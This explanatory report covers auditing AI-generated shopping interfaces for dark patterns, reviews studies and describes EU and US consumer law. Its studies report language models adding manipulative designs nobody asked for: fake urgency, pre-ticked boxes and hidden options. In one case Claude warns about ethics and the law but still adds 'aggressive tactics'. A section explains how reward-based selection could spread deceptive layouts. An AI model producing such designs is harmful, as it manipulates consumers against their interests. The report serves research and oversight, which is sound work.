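In January 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, demanded Instacart's records of the price tests. A state law in force since November 2025 requires companies to state clearly when they use personal data to affect prices, and James said that Instacart had buried its disclosure behind a link in fine print. She also asked for the sequence of screens that led to the disclosure, according to Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document "Price Experiments"* (2026). A company that generated those screens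 for each customer and kept no copies might have been unable to provide them.

Maryland went further and, since 1 October 2026, has banned food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to set higher prices for consumers (Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues, 2026, *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing*). Consumer Reports' *Maryland Passes First Law in U.S. Banning Personalized Pricing in Grocery Stores* reports advocates' complaints that the exemptions could weaken the law. Even without exemptions, a ban on using personal data might not have covered Instacart's tests if they were as random as the company says.

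On 28 October 2026, the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies, including Walmart, Uber and Delta Air Lines, to explain how they set prices. The companies have 45 days from receiving the order to document the data, tools and procedures they use. The order is part of a market study, and the FTC has not accused any of them of breaking the law. Instacart repeated that it does not use personal information to set prices (Durbin, 2026, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others*). The volunteers could not test that statement, but the company's internal documents might show whether it is true.

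### Comparing screens instead of prices

A price is a single number for a defined product. When two people see different prices for the same eggs in the same store at the same minute, an auditor can rule out stock, timing and location as causes. The auditor does not need to know the correct price or go back to the page. This comparison does not work for generated interfaces, because any two of them nearly always differ.

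An audit of generated interfaces could still use synchronised sessions if the volunteers shared a task, such as cancelling a free trial they had all started the day before. Everyone could paste in the same request so that differences in wording did not affect the screens. The findings would then apply only to that request.

As with simulated users, the auditor would have to choose the features to compare in advance. The list might look like this:

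| Feature | What the volunteer records | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to cancel | A video from the first request to the confirmation | The number of steps, and the share of people who never finish |
| Position of the refusal option | The whole screen, including parts that require scrolling | How often refusing takes more effort than accepting |
| Claims of urgency | The wording and any countdown clock | How often a deadline or low-stock message appears |
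| Price and renewal terms | Every screen up to the request for payment | How often the full terms appear before that request |

The people who label the recordings should not know which group each volunteer belonged to.

Such an audit would need more participants than the Instacart study. With about 39 usable baskets per test, a price that Instacart showed to 8% of shoppers had a 96% chance of appearing at least once. That was enough to show that several prices existed, but comparing how often a feature appears in two groups takes a larger sample. If claims of urgency appeared on 10% of new customers' screens and 20% of long-standing customers' screens, an auditor would need about 200 usable recordings from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would have to recruit about 900 people if the same share of submissions were usable as in the Instacart study.

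The auditor could also test whether personal data caused a difference, which the Instacart study could not settle. The auditor could ask a random half of the volunteers to disconnect their email and purchase history from the assistant before the session. If manipulative features were much more common in the interfaces shown to the other half, the personal data would be the likely reason.

Real inboxes would also help auditors detect targeting based on traits that simulated users lack. In the earlier example, a false countdown clock was aimed at people who had received a notice about a missed payment. If 400 volunteers connected their inboxes, about ten would see the clock.

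### Which volunteers and recordings are missing

Many of the Instacart volunteers were active members of Consumer Reports who had taken part in one of its earlier research projects. They also had to manage a video call, a shopping app and screenshots at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative acknowledges that the volunteers had fairly high digital skills and were not representative of the American population.

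This matters little for the main finding, because Instacart was showing several prices at once regardless of who the shoppers were. It would matter more for an audit of manipulation, because people who are confident with technology may see different generated screens than others and get past the same obstacles more easily. An audit without older or less experienced users could therefore miss the people most at risk.

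The researchers also had to discard 244 of the 437 submissions. Some volunteers did not want to create an account, some had items missing from their screenshots, and others chose the wrong size or store. Discarding these submissions is reasonable in a price comparison. But in an audit of cancellation screens, an incomplete recording may mean that the volunteer could not find how to cancel, so the auditor should count it as a possible result.

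### RegretsReporter and the Ad Observatory

Two earlier projects used browser extensions, small programs that people add to their web browsers, to collect records over many months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, launched RegretsReporter in 2020 to study YouTube's recommendations. Volunteers pressed a button to report a video they regretted watching. Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that people could report whatever had troubled them.

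Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) found that 71% of the reports were about videos YouTube had recommended, and that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. Research assistants judged that about 12% of the reported videos broke YouTube's rules or should not have been recommended under them. The other reports could still reflect distress, but they were not evidence that YouTube had failed to follow its own policy.

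Of the 37,380 people who installed the extension, 1,662 (about 4%) sent the 3,362 reports that Mozilla analysed. The rest may have seen nothing they regretted, missed something they would have regretted, or not bothered to send a report. We can't tell which from the number of reports.

Mozilla's second study relied less on volunteers' judgement. It used data from 22,722 people to test whether YouTube changed its recommendations when people told it what they did not want. Mozilla later released the data from both studies for other researchers. One of its senior fellows called such projects very resource-intensive and out of reach for independent researchers on small budgets. In February 2024, Chrome's extension store still had the December 2022 version of Mozilla's extension.

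New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook. Its browser extension automatically copied the advertisements that volunteers saw, along with Facebook's explanation of why it showed them each one, so the volunteers didn't have to notice anything wrong. More than 6,500 people had installed it by October 2020, when Facebook told the researchers to stop. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising library and other research tools.

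Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and cited its 2019 privacy settlement with the FTC. An FTC official replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The reply did not get the researchers their accounts back. Although volunteers had agreed to share what they saw, the project still depended on Facebook, which could shut the researchers out.

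### Donating data under the law

In its 2021 report, Mozilla asked lawmakers to protect researchers who use methods that platforms don't provide. The EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers access to public data. Since October 2025, vetted researchers can also request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, but these rules don't cover most shops.

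Volunteers can also request their own data under the GDPR, often in a format they can pass on to someone else. Researchers in the Netherlands developed Port, a tool that opens such a file on the volunteer's device, extracts the parts relevant to a study and lets the volunteer review them before sending anything. In the United States, Northeastern University's National Internet Observatory has recruited people to share data through a browser extension and a phone app.

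A file from the company contains only what the company kept, so a discarded screen would probably be missing. A browser extension can copy the screen while it is open, but neither the GDPR's access right nor the Digital Services Act clearly requires a company to allow the extension.

The Instacart volunteers avoided much of this problem by using their own accounts and taking screenshots by hand. A company can block an automated tool more easily than it can stop people from taking screenshots of their own shopping baskets, but someone has to organise each session.

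### What a recording gives away

A screenshot of a grocery basket reveals fairly little, but a recording of a generated interface could include the user's questions about an illness or debt. If the assistant has access to email, the recording may also include messages from people who never agreed to take part. Facebook made a similar complaint about the Ad Observatory.

Volunteers therefore need some control over their recordings. Mozilla let RegretsReporter users inspect the data it had collected and request its deletion. An auditor could also blur names or crop the image, but these changes might remove part of the design and would make it easier for the company to question the evidence. One solution is for the volunteer to keep the original and send the auditor an edited copy and a digital fingerprint of the original. If a court later needed the original, the fingerprint would show whether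 anyone had changed it since.

### A dog that barks at manipulation

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) at the MIT Media Lab and KASIKORN Labs in Thailand tested a tool that looks for manipulation while a person is using a service. The tool placed an animated dog beside a chatbot. A separate language model checked each exchange, and when it detected a dark pattern, the dog barked, named the suspected type and asked the user to think again. The tool did not change the chatbot's answer or tell the user what to choose.

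In the experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the chatbot's answers during the conversation, but the researchers told it to manipulate the user in ten of its 28 turns. In those turns it flattered people, favoured one product, claimed human memories or feelings, slipped in subjects they had not asked about, or gave harmful advice. In one case, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

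The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 30. One group got no help. Two learned about the dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. The other two saw warnings during the conversation, and one of these had to write a reply to each warning before continuing.

| Help given | Share of manipulative suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
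| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Of the people who could dismiss the warnings, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those without help. No other group differed significantly from the group without help. The researchers had expected the written reply to make the warnings more effective, but found no evidence that it did. With 30 people per group, they could easily have missed smaller effects of the other kinds of help.

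The choices had no real consequences, because nobody paid for a hotel. The results also cover only decisions that followed a planned manipulation, so they do not show whether the warnings put people off good suggestions too.

### How often the dog was wrong

The classifier was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model anyone can download. Its labels matched the script on 92% of turns when the researchers chose it from nine candidates, but on about 80% in the experiment. On average, it missed 1.3 of the ten scripted patterns and flagged 4.4 of the 18 turns that were supposed to be harmless. About a third of the turns it flagged therefore had no scripted pattern.

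The script may have been wrong in some of the disagreements, because GPT-4o did not always follow its instructions. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 150 turns without seeing the script. Each found a dark pattern in 88% of the turns that should have had one and in 2% of the others. Most of the dark patterns that the classifier flagged where the script had none were therefore probably false positives.

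The dog barked at roughly one harmless turn in four. In ordinary conversations, where manipulation may be much rarer, most of its warnings would be false, and people might soon learn to ignore them. The participants used the tool for less than an hour, so the experiment could not test whether the benefit would last.

### Manipulation that nobody reports

Participants could click a flag beside any message that they thought contained a dark pattern, but 120 of the 150 never flagged a scripted pattern. Participants without warnings flagged 3.7% of the scripted patterns on average. Warnings did not significantly increase this share, although people who could dismiss them followed fewer manipulative suggestions.

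This is a serious problem for audits that depend on reports. If users reported 3.7% of manipulative screens, an auditor would receive about one report for every 27 such screens. The reports could also mislead the auditor about which patterns were common. Participants flagged 14% of the turns in which the chatbot claimed human experiences, but only 2% of those in which it slipped in an unrelated subject. If both occurred equally often, the first would appear in seven times as many reports.

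These figures come from a chat, and people may find a pre-ticked box easier to spot than flattery. But manipulation in a generated interface would be particularly hard to notice if the only sign of it was that other people got a better screen. For example, a volunteer who saw the ketchup with a crossed-out price of $5.59 had no reason to report it.

### Watching a screen that appears once

A company can discard its own copy of a generated page, but it first has to send the page to the user's browser, which runs the code and draws the screen. A monitoring program in that browser can examine the page while it is open. It has access to the version based on the user's real history, without a second visit or a fake account. It could check which boxes start out ticked, measure the buttons, track what happens after a click and save a copy before the page disappears.

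The monitor could also compare screens over time. If a user saw a "last chance" offer on Monday and the same offer with a new deadline on Tuesday, the monitor would have a record of both, even if the two screens had nothing else in common.

So far, AI Watchdog has read only the text of chats on a website the researchers built, using a classifier on a system they hosted. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose a browser extension with a smaller model that could run on the user's device. They consider local processing essential for privacy, because a company that read everyone's conversations could learn who is easiest to manipulate. They also want independent audits of the monitor itself, because it could steer people towards bad choices as well as away from them.

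For generated interfaces, the monitor would have to examine layout as well as words, because text that looks fair on its own may mislead when it is set in small grey type under a large button. Some checks, such as looking for a pre-ticked box or adding up the charges, would not need a language model.

An audit could use monitors of this kind to record screens whether or not anyone noticed a problem. Each volunteer's device could answer the fixed list of questions and send only the answers, to keep the screens private. Volunteers would still have to release a random sample of screens for people to check, because a classifier as error-prone as the one in AI Watchdog would produce unreliable totals. Some monitors should show no warnings, since a warning can change what the user clicks and so what the generator shows next.

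Browser extensions generally cannot read the screens of separate phone apps, so they would miss many generated interfaces. A monitor also cannot read the generator's instructions or check whether a shop really has only two items left. Because the user controls the device that holds the saved copy, the company can still argue that someone altered it. Similar recordings from volunteers who do not know one another would weaken that argument.

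## Tests of whether language models add dark patterns unasked

An auditor can also examine the generator instead of the screens it discards. The auditor sends the generator many controlled requests, saves the results and counts how often a dark pattern appears, then changes one part of the request and counts again. This requires no volunteers or fake accounts, and anyone with the same requests and version of the generator can repeat the test.

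Researchers have mostly tested bare models and design tools, not generators that serve the public. In the largest test, the models put at least one dark pattern in more than half of the shop components they wrote, even when the instructions did not mention sales. That figure depends on the researchers' broad definition of dark patterns.

### 1,080 pieces of an online shop

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) at the University of California San Diego had four models each write 15 common parts of a shopping site, such as a search panel, a basket, a banner with current deals and a form for cancelling a membership. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3.

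The user's message only named the component. The system instructions told the model to act as an expert web developer, make the component closely resemble a real shopping site and write real text instead of placeholders. For a third of the components, the instructions did not mention anyone's interests. For another third, they added nine business rules, such as maximising sales and order size and minimising abandoned baskets. For the rest, they added seven usability rules, such as giving clear feedback. None of these instructions mentioned dark patterns. The researchers ran each combination six times, which produced 15 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 1,080 components.

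The models wrote no JavaScript, the code that makes a page respond to the user, so the components had a fixed appearance and could do little. To learn how each component was meant to work, the researchers also had the model explain its design choices, what would make the component appear and what users could do with it.

Four people with backgrounds in interaction design labelled the results using the scheme by Gray, Santos and colleagues. They disagreed a lot at first, so they wrote a handbook with clearer criteria. Agreement beyond chance averaged 0.82 out of 1 over the whole study. A pattern counted only if at least two of the four marked it.

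At least one dark pattern appeared in 603 components (55.8%), and two or more appeared in 330 (30.6%). All 72 deal banners contained at least one, as did 95.8% of the membership sign-up forms and 81.9% of the cancellation forms, but only 5.6% of the search panels did. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 60.7%.

### What the annotators counted

Nearly two-thirds of the 1,061 dark patterns were interface interference, which uses the layout or appearance to favour some choices. The most common specific designs were:

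| Design | Example | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Colour that plays on emotion | A bright red button meant to create urgency | 226 |
| Hidden information | A sign-up form that collects an email address without a privacy policy | 114 |
| Forced registration or sign-in | A membership window that the shopper cannot close | 109 |
| Sense of loss | A warning that a member who cancels may never get the same price again | 47 |
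| No way back | A basket that does not let the shopper remove items | 31 |
| Information without context | A high star rating with no number of reviews | 24 |

Colour accounts for about a fifth of the total, and few regulators would take a company to court over the colour of a button. A missing privacy policy is more serious, but on a finished site it might appear in a part of the page that the model was not asked to write.

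The labels for forced registration depend heavily on the models' explanations. A membership form is harmless if the shopper chose to open it, but not if it blocks the way to the basket. The annotators could not tell which was the case from the code alone, so they often had to judge behaviour that the model had only described. These explanations helped them interpret the designs, but they are also generated text and may not give the real cause of a design choice. The 55.8% is therefore best read as the share of components that trained designers would object to, which is probably much higher than the share that would break a law.

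Chen and colleagues also compared their results with Mathur and colleagues' 2019 crawl of 11,000 shops, in which 91% of the dark patterns were social engineering, such as low-stock messages, and only 5.6% were interface interference. Chen and colleagues concluded that models steer people through visual design more than human designers do. But the 2019 crawl relied on text, so it would have missed most misleading colours and button sizes, which may explain much of the difference.

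### The effect of mentioning sales

A dark pattern appeared in 52.5% of the components written without any mention of interests. The business rules raised this share to 68.3% and the total number of dark patterns from 294 to 504. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The usability rules lowered the share to 46.7%, but a drop of that size would arise by chance about one time in eight.

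The business result is the strongest evidence in this field, because the models, components and other instructions stayed the same. It is also worrying because the rules look ordinary, and a shop owner could ask for larger orders and fewer abandoned baskets without wanting to deceive anyone. But the researchers tested only one list of business rules, so milder wording might have had a smaller effect.

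In a second study, they tested three additions to the instructions meant to reduce the number of dark patterns. They used six of the component types and two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The first addition was a single sentence telling the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs. The second described six kinds of deception to avoid. The third listed 12 principles based on human values, such as privacy, informed consent and autonomy. The table compares the results with the matching components from the first study.

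| Addition to the instructions | Components with a dark pattern, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| None | 39 (54.2%) |
| Usability rules | 41 (56.9%) |
| Avoid deceptive designs | 35 (48.6%) |
| Six kinds of deception to avoid | 33 (45.8%) |
| Human values | 28 (38.9%) |

The differences in the table were not statistically significant, although Chen and colleagues call the human values list the most effective. If the list lowers the rate by 15 percentage points, a study would need about 165 components per version, rather than the 72 used here, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

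The two models also responded differently to the human values list. The number of Gemini components with a dark pattern fell from 22 of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. These samples are small, but a company that changes its model should not assume its old safeguards still work.

### ChatGPT and the imaginary shoe shop

In an earlier experiment, run in 2024, every final page that ChatGPT built contained dark patterns. This result is often wrongly summarised as applying to every page it built. Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, had 20 people use ChatGPT to build a page for a fictitious shoe company. Half made a product page and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. After getting a basic version, they made two more requests, asking ChatGPT to increase sales of the company's own shoe or the number of sign-ups.

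The participants had to state the goal and leave the design to ChatGPT. The researchers discarded sessions in which people asked for particular buttons or colours, or used words such as "force".

Fourteen of the 20 first pages had no dark patterns. After the two rounds of commercial requests, all 20 had at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. ChatGPT added discounts, customer testimonials and limited-time offers. It gave only one warning, a mild one advising a participant to handle a pre-ticked newsletter box carefully "to avoid negative reactions". Most participants were satisfied with their pages, and only four raised concerns, for example that the reviews were fake.

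Everyone in the experiment asked twice for better commercial results, though nobody asked for deception. No comparison group asked for two rounds of improvements without a commercial goal, so some of the increase could have come from making the pages more elaborate. The later San Diego study avoided this problem by changing only the list of rules. The shoe shop in the earlier experiment was also imaginary, so any discount or review that ChatGPT added had to be invented.

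Krauß and colleagues then gave the prompts from five of the sessions to two other models. The final pages from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had two to six dark patterns, and those from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had zero to two. Gemini sometimes failed to make the changes it proposed, so its low count is weak evidence that it was more careful. Claude once explicitly warned about ethics and the law but still added what it called "aggressive tactics".

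### Testing whole design tools

In *When Designers Meet GenAI*, Ye, Hu and colleagues tested Figma Make, Lovable and Vercel's v0, three commercial products that turn a written description into a working screen. Such products combine a language model with other parts, such as component libraries and templates.

The researchers collected 127 prompts from 16 professional designers for eight privacy-related tasks, such as making a cookie banner or a page for deleting an account. They ran every prompt five times on each tool. Figma Make produced dark patterns in 64.4% of runs, Lovable in 66.1% and v0 in 63.5%. As in the San Diego study, the definition of a dark pattern was broad and included an "Accept" button that was more prominent than the alternative.

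The designers did not reliably catch dark patterns. Of the 17 interviewed, 13 had never heard of them. After the researchers explained the idea, 13 could not find any in the screens they had just made with Figma Make. Several defended the brighter "Accept" button because it helped users tell the options apart. When a generator sends a page straight to a customer, no designer checks it.

To find out which instructions mattered, the researchers removed one sentence at a time from the prompts and ran Figma Make five times on each new version. Dark patterns became more common after they removed 26 of the sentences and less common after they removed four others. For example, one designer's prompt for a page where users request their data included "make it feel secure and respectful". None of the five pages generated with this sentence had a dark pattern, but all five generated without it did,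 because users had to go through several extra pages.

Some of the other effects are less certain. The sentence "keep it clear, minimal, and easy to complete" reduced the number of sign-up pages with a pre-ticked newsletter box from five out of five to two out of five. If the sentence had no effect, a split this uneven in its favour would still occur about one time in 12, compared with one in 252 for the split on the data request page. Chance probably explains some of the smaller changes, because so many sentences were tested.

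Ye and colleagues also examined 12 cases in which one tool did much worse than the others on the same prompt. In five, the tool misinterpreted its own code. For example, when a designer asked for buttons of the same colour, Lovable logged both as blue, but the "Decline" button was white except in dark mode. In the other seven, the tool combined incompatible parts. Figma Make once made "Decline" invisible by putting white text on a white background. Bugs like these make it as hard for users to refuse as if the designs had been chosen to increase sales.

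### What could cause the patterns

One likely cause is training data. Models learn from a web full of dark patterns and may reproduce them as normal design. Half of the San Diego components had a dark pattern even without business rules, which fits this explanation. But the instructions also told the models to imitate real shopping sites, so the models may have copied the sites' dark patterns because they were told to imitate them. The researchers could have tested this by removing that instruction. Training two otherwise identical models, one of them on data without dark patterns, would be a more direct test, but it would be expensive.

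Instructions that favour sales are a separate cause of dark patterns, and the San Diego experiment isolates their effect. In the study of design tools, ordinary software errors were another cause.

None of these experiments tests whether optimising for clicks or ratings leads to dark patterns. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, Zinke-Wehlmann reviewed 28 studies, mostly about chatbots, and summarised the argument that training for goals such as engagement can favour manipulation that no designer intended. The review did not test this argument.

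In *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces*, Pandey (2026) goes further and claims that systems which optimise themselves develop manipulative behaviour that nobody programmed, such as a deliberate delay followed by an offer of a faster paid plan. The evidence does not support this. Pandey tested a detection program on 2,100 web pages, half of which contained dark patterns, and reports 91% precision and 88% recall. These scores measure how well the program sorted the pages. The paper does not show that a model wrote any of them, and it does not compare a system before and after optimisation.

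Pandey's other evidence is an online survey in which people in India reported delays followed by prompts to upgrade. Pandey does not say how many people took part or what share reported this. The delays could have come from busy servers, and Pandey acknowledges that the detection program sometimes misclassified network delays as deliberate.

### How a reward could spread a design that nobody requested

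The mechanism is plausible, although the evidence is missing. The Stanford generator by Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one in San Diego, scores several drafts of a page in each round and bases the next round on the best one.

Suppose that a shop uses this process and scores the drafts on predicted sales of its annual plan. One draft in ten happens to show the monthly plan in small grey type, and such drafts always get the highest score. The generator writes five drafts in each of five rounds, or 25 altogether. The chance that at least one has the grey type is:

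1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

Once a draft with the grey type wins a round, later drafts build on it, so about 93% of customers would see the grey type, compared with 10% if the shop had shown everyone the first draft. In practice, a misleading page would not win every time, so the effect would be weaker. But even a modest advantage would make the grey type more common with each round.

A generator could add misleading grey type to a page without anyone asking for it. The model that scores the pages would only need to predict sales accurately, and would not need to recognise the type as misleading. Amazon's managers gave up clearer sign-up screens after fewer people joined Prime. A generator rewarded for sign-ups could make the same choice for every customer without a manager's involvement.

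An auditor could test whether the selection process adds dark patterns by running the same generator with a score for sales, with a score for clarity and with no score. The auditor could also compare the first-round drafts, including the rejected ones, with the pages that customers saw. If grey type appeared in 10% of the drafts but 90% of the pages, the selection process would be the likely cause.

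### What a laboratory test leaves out

A company's live generator runs with instructions that a laboratory test lacks. In the San Diego study, one short list of business rules raised the rate of dark patterns by 16 percentage points, and a live generator's instructions can be far longer. Testing the model without those instructions could therefore underestimate the problem in a product that pushes sales, or overestimate it in one with good safeguards.

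The experiments also left out personal data. Krauß and colleagues suggest that a shop could add a customer's data to a prompt like the ones their participants wrote and ask for a page that makes that customer more likely to buy, but they did not test this. The San Diego study examined components one at a time, so it could not detect an overly long cancellation process, and its components had no working countdown clocks.

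The named models in these tests came out in 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the models in use in late 2026. Newer models may be better at following instructions to avoid deception, but also better at increasing sales. In the San Diego study, the two models that the researchers describe as reasoning-oriented produced the most components with dark patterns. The study tested only four models, which differ in many other ways, so this could easily be a coincidence.

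A company may also change its model or instructions the week after an audit. If the true rate of a dark pattern rose from 5% to 8%, an auditor would need to check about 1,060 pages before the change and 1,060 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The San Diego annotators labelled about that many components by hand in their whole first study.

The rate at which a model adds a dark pattern can make a complaint more or less believable, though it cannot prove what one person saw. Suppose an auditor runs the complainant's request 1,000 times, with the same data and the instructions that were in force that day. If 600 of the pages have a pre-ticked box, the company will find it hard to dismiss the complaint as a fluke. If none do, the complainant may still be right, but the auditor should look for another explanation, such as a missing input.

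### What access an auditor would need

Ye and colleagues could see little of how the commercial tools worked, which limited what they could say about causes. For a proper test of a live generator, an auditor would need:

- a test copy of the complete generator, including its search tools and post-processing, that stays the same during the audit;
- the system instructions, with the date of every change;
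- a list of the user data that the generator can receive, and a way to replace them with invented data;
- the scores that the company uses to choose between drafts, and a sample of the rejected ones;
- notice when the company changes any of these.

With this access, the auditor could repeat the sentence-by-sentence test on the company's own instructions. The auditor could also test for targeting that sock puppets would miss, such as showing the false countdown clock to people whose email includes a notice about a missed payment. An auditor who knew that the generator could read email could put such a notice directly into its input, but would still have to think of trying it.

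The auditor should also send the same requests to the live product from undisclosed accounts, in case the test copy behaves better.

### A shared benchmark and a severity score

Each team has so far used its own requests and counting rules, so nobody can compare the results directly. A benchmark, a fixed set of tests that anyone can run on any model, would help. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has 660 prompts in six categories, including flattery and bias towards a company's own products. *DarkBench+* (2026) has 2,088 test samples in Chinese and English. But both test conversations, so a model could do well on them and still write a sign-up window that users can't close.

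Lin's *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* proposes a benchmark that would collect 600 interface designs from three kinds of design tool, using neutral, business-oriented, creative and openly manipulative requests. A program would flag suspicious designs, and people would review them. Lin has published the plan but no results.

The reviewers would also give every confirmed dark pattern a severity weight. Emotional pressure, such as a button that makes people feel guilty, would count as 1. A serious cost in time or privacy would count as 3, and direct financial or legal harm as 5. The tool's total would be its Deception Severity Index:

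index = (1 × number of medium patterns) + (3 × number of high patterns) + (5 × number of critical patterns)

By this measure, a tool that produced 30 guilt-inducing buttons would get the same score, 30, as one that produced six unannounced charges. If critical patterns counted as 10 instead of 5, the second tool would score twice as high as the first. Lin does not derive the weights from measured harm, so a ranking could depend on an arbitrary choice. The benchmark's results should at least include the number of patterns at each level, so that readers can apply their own weights.

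The plan would also have people review only the designs that the program flagged, so any dark pattern it missed would count as safe. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged designs would help estimate how many it missed. The benchmark should report results for openly manipulative requests separately, because these test whether a tool refuses to deceive people when asked, rather than whether it adds dark patterns unasked.

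A public benchmark also lets companies tune their models to the test, so the organisers should keep some of the requests secret and replace them regularly. The benchmark would be most useful if companies had to run it on their live generators, with their real instructions, after every major change.

Many test pages would still be hard to score for severity. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription without warning belongs in the most serious category, but a test page has no billing system behind it, so a reviewer who sees that the page doesn't mention a charge can't tell whether the company would charge the user.

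## The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act and the burden of proof

A test page can't show whether a company would charge the customer, but a law can ban a misleading screen even if no one loses money. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. An authority would have to prove what the screen contained but would not need to find a victim.

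### From 27 national laws to one

The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 law against misleading and aggressive selling. A directive works through national laws, so the EU has 27 versions of it. The Act would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. According to the European Commission's proposal, *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), using a regulation is also a legal precondition for enforcing consumer law centrally in some cases. The Act would keep the directive's substance and add rules on matters such as dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions.

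*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's name is a little misleading, because the law would also cover selling in shops and on doorsteps.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The EU took 22 months to adopt the Digital Services Act after the Commission proposed it. At that pace, the new rules would apply from about autumn 2029.

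### The general ban and the blacklist

Article 10 begins with a general rule that traders may not design, organise or operate an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or in a way otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. It then refers to a blacklist of designs that are unfair in all circumstances.

An authority has to prove that a company used a blacklisted design, but does not have to assess the design's effect on consumers. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, welcomes this in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She argues that many of these designs were already unlawful but spread anyway, partly because regulators had to prove they were unfair through complex legal assessments.

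The blacklist has ten designs, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The table covers those named by Domínguez de Olazábal and by Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, and how an authority could prove that each was used if a model had generated the screen for one person.

| Blacklisted design | What one saved screen could show | What else the authority would need |
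|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked add-ons | That the box was ticked | The page's code, to rule out that the user ticked it |
| False low-stock claims | The wording of the claim | The company's stock records for that moment |
| Fake notifications | The wording of the notification | Records of whether the event happened |
| Nagging pop-ups and repeated attempts to reverse a decision | One of the requests | The user's earlier refusal and the other requests |
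| Deliberately complicated ways to refuse | One step | Every step of the route |

In every case, the authority would also need evidence that the copy was genuine.

The countdown clock that restarts is probably covered too, because the 2005 directive already blacklists false claims that an offer will last only a very short time, and the Commission is carrying that list over.

A model can also generate forms of pressure that no list includes. Article 10 therefore lets the Commission add or modify blacklisted designs through delegated acts, secondary rules it can adopt without a new law unless Parliament or the Council objects. Sibony and colleagues welcome this but want the power to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a legal dispute, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a new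 outright ban might be an essential element. Until the Commission updated the list, an authority would have to rely on the general ban.

Some of the other rules depend less on what the screen showed. Stanciuc reports that, under one of them, a free trial could not become a paid plan unless the customer actively accepted. Even if the sign-up screens were gone, an authority could use billing records to find everyone whose trial became a paid plan, then ask the company for evidence that they had agreed.

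### What has to be likely

Suppose a customer has saved a copy of a screen that shows the annual plan as a large button and the monthly plan in small grey type. Months after the original screen had disappeared, an authority could show the copy to 200 people and a plainer version to another 200, then ask both groups which plans were available. If 90 people in the first group overlooked the monthly plan and only 20 in the second did, the authority would have good evidence that the design was likely to mislead.

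The "likely to" standard therefore suits a screen that one person saw once, because the authority doesn't have to establish what the customer was thinking or whether the customer would have bought the monthly plan. But the test depends on a complete copy of the screen. If the customer cropped out a clear description of the monthly plan at the bottom of the page, the result would be unfair to the company.

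The ban also covers how a trader operates an interface, so an authority could try to apply it to the generator as a whole. If repeated tests found the grey type on 5% of screens, a service with 10 million sessions a month would show it about 500,000 times. The company might argue that an interface that is fair 95% of the time is unlikely to deceive anyone. The authority could reply that each of the 500,000 screens was likely to deceive the person who saw it. I expect courts would find the second argument more persuasive, but the wording of the ban does not settle the question.

 

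If courts accepted that reading, an authority could prove a breach by measuring how often the generator produces the design, without recovering the screen any customer saw. The measurement could support a fine or an order to change the generator, but it would not identify which customers deserved a refund.

Under the proposal, a person could be vulnerable because of age or disability, but also because of a misfortune or other circumstance serious enough to impair their judgement. Sibony and colleagues see this as a useful clarification. Domínguez de Olazábal takes a broader view, in which financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch. In the earlier example, a false countdown clock was aimed at people who had missed a payment. One missed payment might not be serious enough to count under the proposal. The clock would be unlawful anyway because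 it was false, but a truthful deadline aimed at the same people would be harder to challenge.

### What Article 25 already bans

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, already bans online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users (Article 25). The new proposal copies much of this wording but adds "likely to", and it covers far more companies.

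Article 25 applies only to online platforms, services that store and publish material for their users, such as social networks and marketplaces. It exempts most small companies. It also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR already covers, including many of the dark patterns found in shops and consent forms. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface.

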